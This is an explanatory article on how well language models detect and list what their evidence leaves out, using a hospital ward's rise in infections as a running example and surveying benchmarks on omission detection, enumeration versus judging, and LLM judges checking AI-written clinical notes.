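# Getting Language Models to List What Their Evidence Leaves Out

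## What can be missing from a model's evidence

A large language model answers a question using what it retained from training and the text in its prompt, which contains the user's instructions and any accompanying documents. Often a search system picks these documents and adds them to the prompt, a step called retrieval. Both kinds of information are incomplete, and a fluent answer gives the reader little sign of where evidence was lacking. One remedy is to have the model write a gap list, which names the sources, hypotheses or evidence missing from its analysis.

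Models tend to fill gaps in their evidence unless told not to. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested two small models with reference material that covered only some parts of each question. With no instruction to stay within the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B on 90%. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut those rates to zero and 6%, though Llama then also held back on 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Stopping a model from inventing things therefore seems easy. Getting it to name what would fill a gap is harder, and the difficulty depends on the kind of gap.

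### A ward with eleven infections

Suppose a hospital ward records four infections in January, five in February and eleven in March, and a manager asks a model why. The model holds six documents:

1. the ward's monthly infection counts
2. a summary of an infection-control meeting in early April
3. the staffing rota for March
4. the cleaning schedule
5. a file of complaints from patients and staff
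6. an email from the ward's head nurse, which mentions a laboratory report on the March samples

At the April meeting, a doctor pointed out that three of the eleven patients already had symptoms when they arrived on the ward. The full minutes record this but the summary leaves it out, so the model counts eleven infections caught on the ward when the true number may be eight. This is an omission, a fact that belongs in a text but is missing from it, and models are poor at spotting omissions.

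The laboratory report is a source the model never read. It would show whether the eleven patients carried the same strain, which would answer most of the question.

Nobody considered another explanation, a change in testing. On 1 March the hospital began to test every patient on the ward weekly, where before it had tested only those with symptoms. More testing finds more infections, so the change could explain some or all of the rise. *Lesson 6*, a training text on outbreaks from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), warns that reported cases can rise because of new reporting procedures, a changed case definition, better diagnostics or laboratory error. Even a new infection control nurse who reports cases more consistently can produce an increase. *Pseudo-squared* (Hasegawa, Sekar and colleagues, 2025) defines a pseudo-outbreak as a rise in the organisms a laboratory identifies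 without clinical evidence of infection.

Changes in testing can have a large effect on recorded cases. Al Mohajer and Lasco (2026), in *Enhanced C. auris screening and rapid diagnostics in cluster units*, followed a Texas hospital that went from screening every two weeks to every week for *Candida auris*, a drug-resistant yeast. Detections of patients carrying the yeast rose from 5.3 to 13.8 a month, while new clinical cases fell from 2.5 to 2.0. Recorded rates can also fall when testing changes. Gupta, Selig and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of switching from polymerase chain reaction-only to two-step Clostridioides difficile testing*, studied hospitals that added a confirmatory test for this gut infection. At one of them, the recorded rate of hospital-onset cases fell from 5.7 to 1.3 per 10,000 patient days. Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have played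 a part, but differences this large are reason enough to ask about testing.

The remaining gap is evidence that ought to exist but does not appear. One theory at the meeting was that cleaning had slipped in March. If it had, somebody would probably have complained, but the complaints file contains nothing about cleaning. This counts against the theory if the file is a complete record of the ward's complaints for March, but not if it is a selection that someone pulled together for another purpose. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that the evidence must be complete for its own scope, and that scope must contain the scope of the question. In the paper's example, a full index of a conference's main-track papers cannot show that no paper in any track had a certain title. The paper reports substantial over-closure across three families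 of models, meaning that the models concluded something did not exist when the evidence searched was too incomplete to show it.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Anyone who reads the head nurse's email knows that a laboratory report exists and that the folder does not contain it. The report is therefore a known unknown, a gap the reasoner is aware of. The new testing policy was an unknown unknown for everyone at the meeting, because it never occurred to them that there might be one. US defence planners were using both terms by the late 1960s, and Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, made them famous at a press briefing in 2002. Both labels depend on the reasoner, so the policy was not an unknown for the laboratory manager who wrote it.

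The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford raises a version of this worry. He argues that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. Critics answer that each scientist can miss an alternative without science as a whole missing it, and Ruhmkorff defends that criticism against two replies in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. The criticism is encouraging for the ward because a model's training text covers far more epidemiology than the people at the meeting have read, so an explanation that none of them thought of may be common in it.

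A model can allow for causes it hasn't thought of by assigning some probability to "something else". For example, it might give 50% to poor cleaning, 30% to short staffing and 20% to any cause not yet on the list. Philosophers call that last entry a catch-all, and many of them think it is defective because it means only "none of the above", which leaves no principled basis for setting its probability. The philosopher de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects that argument and treats the discovery of a new possibility as a refinement that splits the catch-all. In the simplest case, when the testing policy comes to mind, it takes its share from the 20% and the rest stays in the catch-all. Whoever is right about the probabilities, naming the specific possibility helps a person checking the analysis, who can ask the laboratory whether the ward changed how it tests but can't look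 up "other factors may have contributed".

### Where the missing item could come from

Which technique to use depends on whether the missing item was in the model's training data but the model does not mention it, whether the evidence contains traces of it, or whether nothing available points to it.

In the testing policy example, a current model almost certainly has the general idea that a change in testing can inflate infection counts, but it may not bring this up unprompted. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models store a fact but fail to recall it, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the statement or answer a question there. To test recall, they asked four questions without that context, two of them in reverse ("Which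 band played its first gig at this club?" rather than "Where did this band play its first gig?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models missed when answering without it. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but not when it could pick from a list.

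Trying again does not always work. *Inside-Out* (2025) documents cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. Researchers have therefore studied cues. The probe in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives the model only the first token of the answer, roughly a word or part of one, and leaves it to produce the rest. These studies use quiz questions, which ask for the missing fact. The manager's question does not mention testing, so it gives the model even less help. The model needs a cue, such as a checklist of common causes or a premortem, in which it assumes that its conclusion turned out wrong and lists the reasons.

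A model cannot learn from its training that this particular laboratory report exists, but it can learn this from the email. Evidence often contains traces of what is missing, such as a citation to a paper that is not in the folder or a table with no row for February. If the items in the ward's meeting summary are numbered 1, 2, 3, 5, a careful reader can infer that the summary skips something, though not that three patients arrived with symptoms. That is enough for a gap list, because the model only has to name the gap and someone else can fetch the minutes.

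Suppose a technician mislabelled a tray of samples in March and told no one. A model can list laboratory error as a possibility because its training covers such errors, but it has no information about this tray, so no prompt can reveal the mistake. Someone has to get new evidence by searching elsewhere, calling the laboratory or testing again. The same is partly true of the testing policy, since a model can list a policy change as a possibility from its training, but only the hospital can confirm that the policy changed.

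### Recall, false alarms and repeated runs

Scoring a gap list requires knowing the real gaps. Recall is the share of the real gaps that the list contains. If the ward case has four gaps and a model names two of them, the laboratory report and the testing policy, its recall is 50%. If the list also includes the March staffing rota, which is already in the evidence as document 3, that is a false alarm, meaning a reported gap that isn't real. A model can raise its recall by listing everything imaginable, but the list would then contain so many false alarms that nobody would read it.

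*Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models identify the cause of their failures, though the models it tested are now old. In its test cases, a model failed because a document was missing, the question was ambiguous or the reasoning was too hard for it. The model had to choose between searching, asking the user and thinking further. GPT-4o recognised only 19% of the cases with a missing document, and when it did diagnose a missing document, it was right 53% of the time. It mostly attributed failures to the question. For example, given a clear request for the best yoga class in New York and a stray document about classes in London, a model might ask whether the user meant London.

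It can be hard to tell a real gap in the evidence from a false alarm. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) gives an example in which the question is how much Metallica earned from its 2004 tour, and the passage reports that the band's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. One answer used that figure. Another was that the passage does not separate tour income from the band's other income. The dataset's label makes this second answer a false alarm, though it might be right on a strict reading of the passage.

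Those two answers came from separate runs. A run is one complete answer to a prompt, and runs of the same prompt can differ because models usually generate text partly at random. Disagreement between runs hints at missing information, but agreement does not rule it out. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the supporting text from 400 question contexts. In 44% of them, the model could answer correctly with the text and gave varying answers without it. In another 10%, it repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

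### Why "I am not sure" falls short

Early work on what models do not know had the simpler aim of making them admit ignorance. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) assembled 6,884 questions, about half with known answers and half without. They call the unanswerable half "known unknowns", meaning that nobody has a definitive answer to them, whereas the contents of the laboratory report are unknown only until somebody opens it. Crowd workers wrote these unanswerable questions in six categories: the future, unsolved problems, matters of opinion, false assumptions, counterfactuals, and questions too vague to answer, such as the exact weight of a watermelon.

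The main test was whether a reply contained, or closely resembled, a stock expression of uncertainty. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.76, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Training on the dataset raised the score of the chat version of Llama 2 13B from 0.55 to 0.79, but the trained models became slightly less accurate on ordinary questions. A reply such as "It is difficult to say why infections rose" would do well on this test without helping the manager. Naming the category would not help her much either, because the categories mostly describe what makes a question unanswerable. Her question has an answer, but the folder lacks the evidence needed to find it.

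Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, trained models to explain why a question has no answer. If a user asks which animal sits on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy, the model should point out that the ornament is a fruit. Liu and colleagues then objected that "I don't know" is the wrong reply to an answerable question, because it misses the chance to find and fix the source of the uncertainty.

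*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) has a useful labelling rule for distinguishing statements about missing information from hedging. A sentence counts only if it states that some input, rule or piece of evidence is absent or unknown. Expressing general uncertainty, being stuck or planning to check does not count. For example, "The cause of the rise remains unclear" would not count, but "The laboratory report mentioned in the head nurse's email is not among the six documents" would, and anyone can check it against the folder.

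To test whether a text is sufficient to answer a question, Jain and Garimella had a small model state, in each of five runs, what specific information was missing. They took the statement most similar to the others and had a stronger model look in the text for the information it described. If the stronger model found it, they judged the text sufficient. On nine of eleven question sets, this method beat both a plain yes-or-no judgement and a method that relies on the model declining to answer. It did worse than both on the other two. On one of those, FaithEval, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 78% for the yes-or-no judgement.

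## Why asking "is anything missing?" works poorly

A person checking the ward's meeting summary could ask a model, "Does the summary mention patients who already had symptoms when they arrived?" This is a presence check, a yes-or-no question about whether a text contains one named item, and the model only has to look for that item. If the person instead asks, "Is anything missing from the summary?", the model has to identify the three patients as a possible omission before it can look for them. Models are much better at presence checks, but a person can only ask for one if they already suspect what is missing.

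### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), the first large test of this problem, gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. This is about the easiest form of the problem, and a short program that compares the two versions would get every case right. The 4,302 cases used poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and code changes from GitHub, and a typical prompt ran to about 5,000 tokens.

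They scored the answers by F1, which also counts precision, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole document. Of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 0.71 and 0.70 with reasoning switched on. o3-mini (0.61), GPT-4.1 (0.49), Grok 3 mini (0.45) and GPT-4o (0.42) came next. The other eight (QwQ-32B, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Mixtral 8x7B) averaged between about 0.40 and 0.15. No model scored above 0.40 on code.

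For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines at the same rate and asked three of the models to find those. The models found nearly all of them:

| Model | Poems, deleted lines | Poems, inserted lines | Code, deleted lines | Code, inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.735 | 0.995 | 0.357 | 0.971 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.302 | 0.995 | 0.313 | 0.921 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.328 | 0.995 | 0.290 | 0.862 |

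This comparison is a little unfair. The inserted lines were about Harry Potter, and the prompt told the models so, which let them find the lines without comparing the two versions. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu et al., 2026) used insertions that blend in, such as invented clauses in legal contracts and invented code in code changes. It also tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. On code changes, these three still found nearly all the inserted lines, while their scores for deleted lines were well below the maximum, so models do seem to find insertions more easily than deletions.

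Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is a problem for checking a real summary, since it may leave out only one important fact. Fu and colleagues guess that a long gap is easier because the model can copy several missing lines in a row, while scattered single lines interrupt the copying. Reasoning improved scores by 7.9% on average but used about 8,000 extra tokens, more than the prompt contained. Some models may have been rewriting the whole document to find the gaps.

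### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism through which a transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses its context. For each token it processes, the model compares that token with earlier ones and draws most of its information from the best matches. It can attend to an inserted line because the line consists of tokens, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the edited copy. The deleted text is still in the original, but it looks like every other line there, and the model has to detect that it matches nothing in the copy.

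To test this, Fu and colleagues put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on poems and from 0.36 to 0.65 on code, and GPT-4.1 mini's rose from 0.30 to 0.50 on poems. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help any reader. Claude still scored only 0.65 on code with every gap marked, so something else must be going wrong. Fu and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis, and they did not examine attention inside a model.

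Later results suggest that attention does not stop a model from finding gaps. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing benchmarks, reran the benchmark with Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 0.99 on poems and 1.00 on number sequences. A first attempt had scored 0.71 over all the texts pooled, because the model stopped following its instructions on long prompts. The final pooled score was 0.96, after the researchers split the work into smaller batches and reran the faulty ones.

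Code remained hard, at 0.45, but for a different reason. Claude 4 Sonnet found practically every deleted line but also listed many that weren't missing. It listed 13 lines per code change when about 4 were missing, and only 29% of the lines it listed were real omissions. This was with a prompt that told it to look only at lines that the change added or removed. With a more generic prompt, it listed 26 lines per change and the score fell to 0.23. It is therefore worth telling the model what kind of item might be missing, even when the person asking cannot name the item.

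Tong and colleagues found that models are also worse at finding deleted lines in contracts when words contain stray spaces, which scanning software often introduces. A moderate number of stray spaces did more harm than a space between every letter. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 throughout but mostly didn't help Gemini 3 Flash.

All these tests put the complete original in the prompt. The ward's model has a harder task because it gets the summary without the minutes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that providing the original may overstate how well models detect omissions. They also note that their setup covers only deleted text, and that a missing reasoning step or piece of evidence is harder to define. When both versions are available, an ordinary file-comparison tool is the better choice.

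### Judging items and listing them

Often there is no original to compare with, so the model has to list the members of a set from what it knows, such as all the plausible causes of the rise in infections. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse models are at listing a set's members than at judging them one at a time.

Their definitions start from a space of candidates, V, in which some subset S* is correct. Judging means taking one candidate x from V and answering yes or no to whether x belongs to S*. Authoring means producing a whole set Ŝ that is supposed to equal S*. An authored set has

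- recall |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |S*|, the share of the correct items that the model listed
- precision |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ|, the share of the listed items that are correct
- F1 = 2|Ŝ ∩ S*| / (|Ŝ| + |S*|), which combines the two.

Judging also gets an F1 score, computed from the yes-or-no answers.

Here is a small example in the style of their main test. The rule is "contains a double letter", and the 15 words are:

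*letter, garden, coffee, window, planet, ribbon, silver, carpet, hammer, orange, basket, mirror, candle, forest, market*

Five of the 15 words contain a double letter: letter, coffee, ribbon, hammer and mirror. To test judging, a researcher asks a separate question about each word, such as whether "ribbon" contains a double letter. To test authoring, the researcher shows the model all 15 words and asks it to list every one that does. If the model answers "letter, coffee, hammer, carpet", it has found three of the five correct words, so recall is 60%. Three of the four words it listed are correct, so precision is 75%. F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 0.67.

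Chen and colleagues used four kinds of reference set:

- **Words:** 240 lists like the one above, with four rules (a double letter, eight or more letters, the letters "th", or a final "s").
- **Numbers:** lists of whole numbers with rules such as "is prime" or "is divisible by 3".
- **Programs:** coding problems for which the model writes a test suite, a set of checks that should accept every correct program. Existing, stricter test suites decide which programs really are correct.
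- **Synonyms:** groups of words with a shared meaning, taken from the lexical database WordNet.

For words and numbers, a computer can work out the correct answer exactly. WordNet lacks some real synonyms, so a model can lose marks for a good answer. The table shows F1 for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at sizes from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

| Model size | Words, listing | Words, judging | Numbers, listing | Numbers, judging |
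|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| 7B | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 72B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Larger models wrote better lists, but their lists were still less accurate than their judgments. On words, the gap was 0.34 for the smallest model, 0.25 for the 7B and 0.29 for the two largest. Models from other families showed a gap in the same direction, though for Mistral 7B it was only 0.04. The number lists are more telling, because the models judged almost perfectly which numbers were prime and still left some out.

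Part of the difficulty is that a model writing a list must decide in one pass what to include and when to stop. When Chen and colleagues tested the 72B model, it scored 0.48 with a free list, 0.71 when asked to write yes or no beside each of the 15 words in a single answer, and 0.72 when asked 15 separate questions. For a large model, then, judging every candidate recovers nearly all of the loss from free listing, though smaller models gained less.

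A 7B model without chat training was no more accurate than the chat version, so the poor results can't be explained just by chat training teaching models to give short answers. The model without chat training wrote longer lists, averaging 8.5 words when about 4.9 were correct, but included the wrong words.

Repeated attempts helped only partly. Pooling 16 lists from the 72B model raised recall on words from 54% to 84%, still below the roughly 98% it reached by judging. In another experiment, the researchers pooled ten answers and had the same model throw out the candidates it judged wrong. They had predicted that this would close the gap, but it gave no consistent improvement over a single answer. The models were bad at judging their own candidates.

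### Writing a rule instead of a list

The same models that wrote poor lists could write the rule almost perfectly. Chen and colleagues asked each model for a short Python function that returns true for exactly the words that fit, and ran it over the 15 words. The functions scored 1.00 for the 3B model, 0.98 for the 7B and 1.00 for the 14B, better than the models' own judgments.

Having the model write code to find gaps works when somebody can state what a complete set looks like. If the infection table should have one row per month, it is better to have the model write a program that finds missing months than to ask it whether any are missing. But the prompts in the experiment had already stated the rule, so the models only had to translate it into code. No function returns all the synonyms of a word, or everything that can raise an infection count.

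The models had no rule to follow for listing synonyms. WordNet gives *archetype*, *original* and *pilot* as words for a thing from which copies are made. The 14B model listed the first two, along with *master*, *template* and several others, but missed *pilot*. Recall rose from 23% for the smallest model to 58% for the largest, so even the largest missed about four in ten of the words WordNet lists.

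The test suites failed in a different way, by being too strict. The Qwen models judged individual programs well, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90 on the main set of problems, yet their suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs. In 70% of the 14B model's suites, a check rejected the benchmark's own reference solution, usually because the model got the expected result wrong or invented a requirement. For one problem about splitting up groups of brackets, it required an error message for malformed input, which the task never mentions. Discarding every suite that rejected a program known to be correct cut the share of correct programs rejected from 58–81% to about 5% or less, but left only 20–39% of the suites.

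### Reviewing a list for omissions

When asked to check lists for mistakes, the models in one test found wrong items far more often than missing ones. Chen and colleagues took 240 correct lists of synonyms and made two damaged versions of each, one with two wrong words added and one with two right words removed. They then asked models what to remove and what to add. The 7B model caught 71% of the added words but restored only 10% of the removed ones. The 14B model caught 86% and restored 15%.

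The 72B model restored 38% of the missing words, more than the smaller models did, but mainly because it suggested far more words. It proposed more than five unsupported additions to each undamaged list, while the smaller models proposed about one.

GPT-5.1 showed a milder form of the same habit. In a word-list version of the test, where it could see all 15 candidates, it caught 94% of the extras and 64% of the omissions. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists and removals from 64% of the lists without errors. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues put its net detection at 30 points for extras and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be chance. The subtraction is rough and probably understates what GPT-5.1 can do, because restoring one particular missing word is harder than adding any word at all. Still, a suggested addition from a reviewer like this can't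 be taken as a sign that the list was incomplete.

Logic also limits what any reviewer, human or machine, can establish. Suppose a reviewer has a perfect judge that can say whether any word the reviewer names belongs in the set. For the example answer, "letter, coffee, hammer, carpet", the reviewer asks about each of the four words and removes *carpet*. Eleven words remain that the answer did not list. If the reviewer asks about only ten of them, the last word could still belong in the set, so the reviewer can't certify that the list is complete.

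Asking one more question solves the problem when there are 15 words, but nobody has a full list of possible causes for an outbreak. To ask about a missing cause, the reviewer must first think of it, which whoever wrote the list failed to do.

A reviewer can still notice an omission. They may happen to think of *ribbon*, ask about it and add it. Outside information can also reveal that something is missing without revealing what. A reviewer who knows that five words qualify can tell that a list of three is incomplete, just as a reader of the ward's meeting summary can tell from the jump from item 3 to item 5 that something was left out. But without such a count, a reviewer who has checked only some of the candidates cannot guarantee that the list is complete.

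A review that only removes wrong entries also shifts a list's errors toward omissions. Removing *carpet* raises precision from 75% to 100% but leaves recall at 60%. Chen and colleagues think they saw this shift in a system that writes school test questions, where a model reviewed each draft answer key over several rounds. Wrong entries became rarer and omissions more common, and among the answer-key errors found at the end, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong entries. But the automated grader that diagnosed those errors was unreliable. When it regraded the open-format questions it had marked as failed, it confirmed only a quarter of its verdicts, so the shift toward omissions is more believable than the exact ratio.

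### What reasoning changes

Nearly all of these results come from models that had to answer without reasoning first, which is an increasingly artificial condition. Chen and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3 out of their tests because its interface does not let users turn reasoning off.

They did repeat the word lists with reasoning for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, at a low effort setting. GPT-5.1's lists improved from 0.67 to 0.98, and the gap between listing and judging fell from 0.26 to 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8's smaller gap fell from 0.08 to 0.04. Reasoning probably helps because it lets the model judge each word against the rule in turn, then list the ones that passed.

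Results were mixed on test suites, where there is no simple rule to apply. Reasoning cut the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 from 0.27 to 0.10, but GPT-5.1 did not improve, and its suites may have become slightly stricter. Nobody ran the synonym task with reasoning, though it is the closest match to the manager's question, since neither has a rule that generates the answers. The study therefore proves neither that current models can't list what is missing nor that reasoning has solved the problem for open-ended questions.

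### Incomplete answer keys as training rewards

Omissions do further damage when a model's list becomes the answer key for training another model. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program rewards the second model's answers when they match the key, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. If the key lacks a correct answer, the second model gets no reward for giving it.

Chen and colleagues had the 14B model write answer keys for 2,400 synonym questions. The keys contained 51% of the words in WordNet's sets, and nine in ten keys lacked at least one word. The researchers then trained the 3B model twice, changing only the key. Before training, 57% of its answers were in WordNet's set. Training on WordNet's own keys raised this to 91%, while training on the model-written keys raised it to only 73%, a difference of 18.5 points. Training the 72B model on the model-written keys lowered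 its score from 74% to 70%.

Omissions don't explain the whole loss. The model-written keys also contained wrong words, and about a quarter of the answers they would have rewarded at the start of training were wrong by WordNet's standard. Only about 12% of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because it mostly gave common synonyms that the keys did include. The better key and the final marks both came from WordNet, which favours the model trained with that key.

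A second experiment avoids that last problem by using number puzzles with exact answers, such as naming a whole number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or 5. The model-written keys were much better in this experiment and contained 93% of the correct answers and hardly any wrong ones. Training on them gave 95.3% accuracy, against 97.2% with perfect keys. The loss of 1.9 points is small, but it appeared in all six pairs of training runs.

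## Checking a document against a list of what it should contain

Models are good at presence checks, but each check needs the name of an item to look for. When the material behind a document is available, a model can supply those names by listing what the material establishes before it looks at the document. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a model the source material without the document under review. Have it list the facts the material establishes, one per item, each with a short supporting quotation. Leaving the document out keeps its omissions from influencing the list.
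2. Grade each fact by how much it matters to the document's readers.
3. Ask a presence check for each fact. The checks can share one prompt if the model answers every one of them.
4. Report each important fact that failed its check by name, with the quotation, so that a person can verify it.

### The ward's meeting summary

The manager's model has only the summary, but whoever wrote the summary also has the full minutes and could run the procedure before sending it out. Suppose the minutes establish five facts:

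| Fact in the minutes | Importance | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The ward recorded eleven infections in March | Critical | Yes |
| Three of the eleven patients had symptoms when they arrived | Critical | No |
| One theory was that cleaning slipped in March | Supporting | Yes |
| Two night shifts in March were a nurse short | Supporting | No |
| The group will meet again in two weeks | Peripheral | No |

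A summary is supposed to leave things out, so not all three missing facts need to be reported. The date of the next meeting, for example, doesn't help explain the infections. The report can therefore be one line: "Missing, critical: three of the eleven patients had symptoms when they arrived (minutes, item 4)."

The procedure would not find the change in testing. Nobody mentioned it at the meeting, so a list drawn from the minutes can't contain it.

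### Where the list can come from

A list drawn from the source is the best way to check whether a document is faithful to that source, and models can write a nearly complete one. The main test of this procedure is *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes published in August. A model listed the facts in medical consultations that the researchers had scripted. The 27 of 30 lists that passed a quality check contained 646 of the 650 facts the scriptwriters had written down. Listing too much is a bigger problem than missing facts. A crude version that drew about 62 facts from each consultation found something missing in 98.7% of the notes that served as complete examples.

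A standard checklist can reveal things that the source never mentions. For example, the CDC's reasons why reported cases rise would give the ward the question "Does the summary state whether testing changed in March?" It doesn't. The summary isn't necessarily wrong, since the meeting may never have discussed testing, but the manager can now ask the laboratory whether testing changed. A standard checklist will miss anything specific to the case, such as a blocked sink in one room.

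The list could also come from a similar complete case, such as the hospital's report on its last outbreak. If that report compared the strains the patients carried, the lack of a comparison this time is easy to notice. But a list based on the old report won't include anything new about this outbreak, or anything the old report's author left out.

The last option is the model's general knowledge, which needs no documents but may not match what an expert would look for. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether chatbots' answers to patients were complete. The models separated complete answers from incomplete ones little better than chance. Even when a model and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time, and 30.2% of the time their concerns were entirely different.

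The ward would do best to use two lists, one from the minutes to catch errors in the summary and one from a checklist to catch what people at the meeting overlooked.

### Grading importance

Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used GPT-4 to find omissions in summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. The model listed the facts in a conversation, identified those missing from the summary, and graded each missing fact by its bearing on the possible diagnoses. For a patient with fatigue, a trip to the mountains of Vermont hardly matters unless the doctor suspects Lyme disease, in which case it could be vital.

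An omitted fact gets an importance penalty *i* of 1 if it is critical, 0.5 if it is important and 0.1 otherwise. It also gets a uniqueness penalty *u* = 1/|S|, where S is the group of facts that point to the same underlying mechanism for or against a diagnosis. If fever and chills both suggest inflammation, each gets 1/2, because a doctor who reads about one can still infer the inflammation. A fact that stands alone gets 1, even if the diagnosis it supports is unlikely. The summary's total is found by taking the larger of the two penalties for each omitted fact and adding them up. In the ward case, the three patients' symptoms are the only evidence in the minutes that some infections began elsewhere, so omitting them would get the full penalty under either measure.

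Three doctors reviewed 330 of these facts. They agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of its importance grades. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's grade before giving their own. The method counted a fact as missing if any part of it was missing. For example, one summary mentioned that a patient was trying to eat less salt but not which foods she was avoiding, and GPT-4 marked this as an omission.

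Models need written criteria to grade consistently. Fox and colleagues measured agreement between two models with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two leading models scored 0.18 without criteria, and kappa was 0.66 with a written rubric, though for a different pair of models and a larger set of items. The ward's rubric might define a critical fact as one that changes the number of infections caught on the ward or makes a cause much more or less likely.

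### Planting omissions in clinical notes

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. The usual automated check is to have another model, called an LLM judge, compare the note with the transcript and point out problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether such judges notice omissions.

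The researchers first needed notes whose omissions they knew for certain. Public datasets pair consultations with notes written by clinicians, but those notes were too unreliable to use as the correct answers. When the researchers had models compare 98 of them with their transcripts, the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one dataset and 7.1 in the other, and more than half the discrepancies in the first were missing facts. One note recorded a definite diagnosis where the doctor had said "i think you've got a little contusion". A judge tested against these notes would have some of its correct answers marked wrong.

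The researchers built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed each consultation's facts without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked that the transcript supported each fact, that the list covered what mattered clinically, and that it included nothing from elsewhere. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note, then made copies of the repaired note, each with a single planted error.

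Deleting a fact completely was hard because 32% of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, mostly because the fact survived somewhere or the note no longer read naturally. The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and its clean version. The flawed note lacks a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

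The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works for Composo, a company that sells AI evaluation tools. One of the two methods the study recommends is the researchers' own design, and one of the judges it beats is Composo's product. The researchers released the note pairs, prompts and judgements so others can check the results.

### How eight judges did

The researchers tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices: whether to check only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether to answer yes or no or give a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. Their main measure is how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean twin, counting ties as half, so that guessing gives 0.50. Someone checking a real note has no clean twin, so they also measured how many notes each judge flagged. These results are for 495 of the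 pairs and 112 clean notes:

| Judge checks for | Answer | Times asked | Score, added or altered content | Score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | 0–10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | 0–10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
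| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | 0–10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every design was good at spotting added or altered content and poor at spotting omissions. Two designs flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged about a third of the clean ones.

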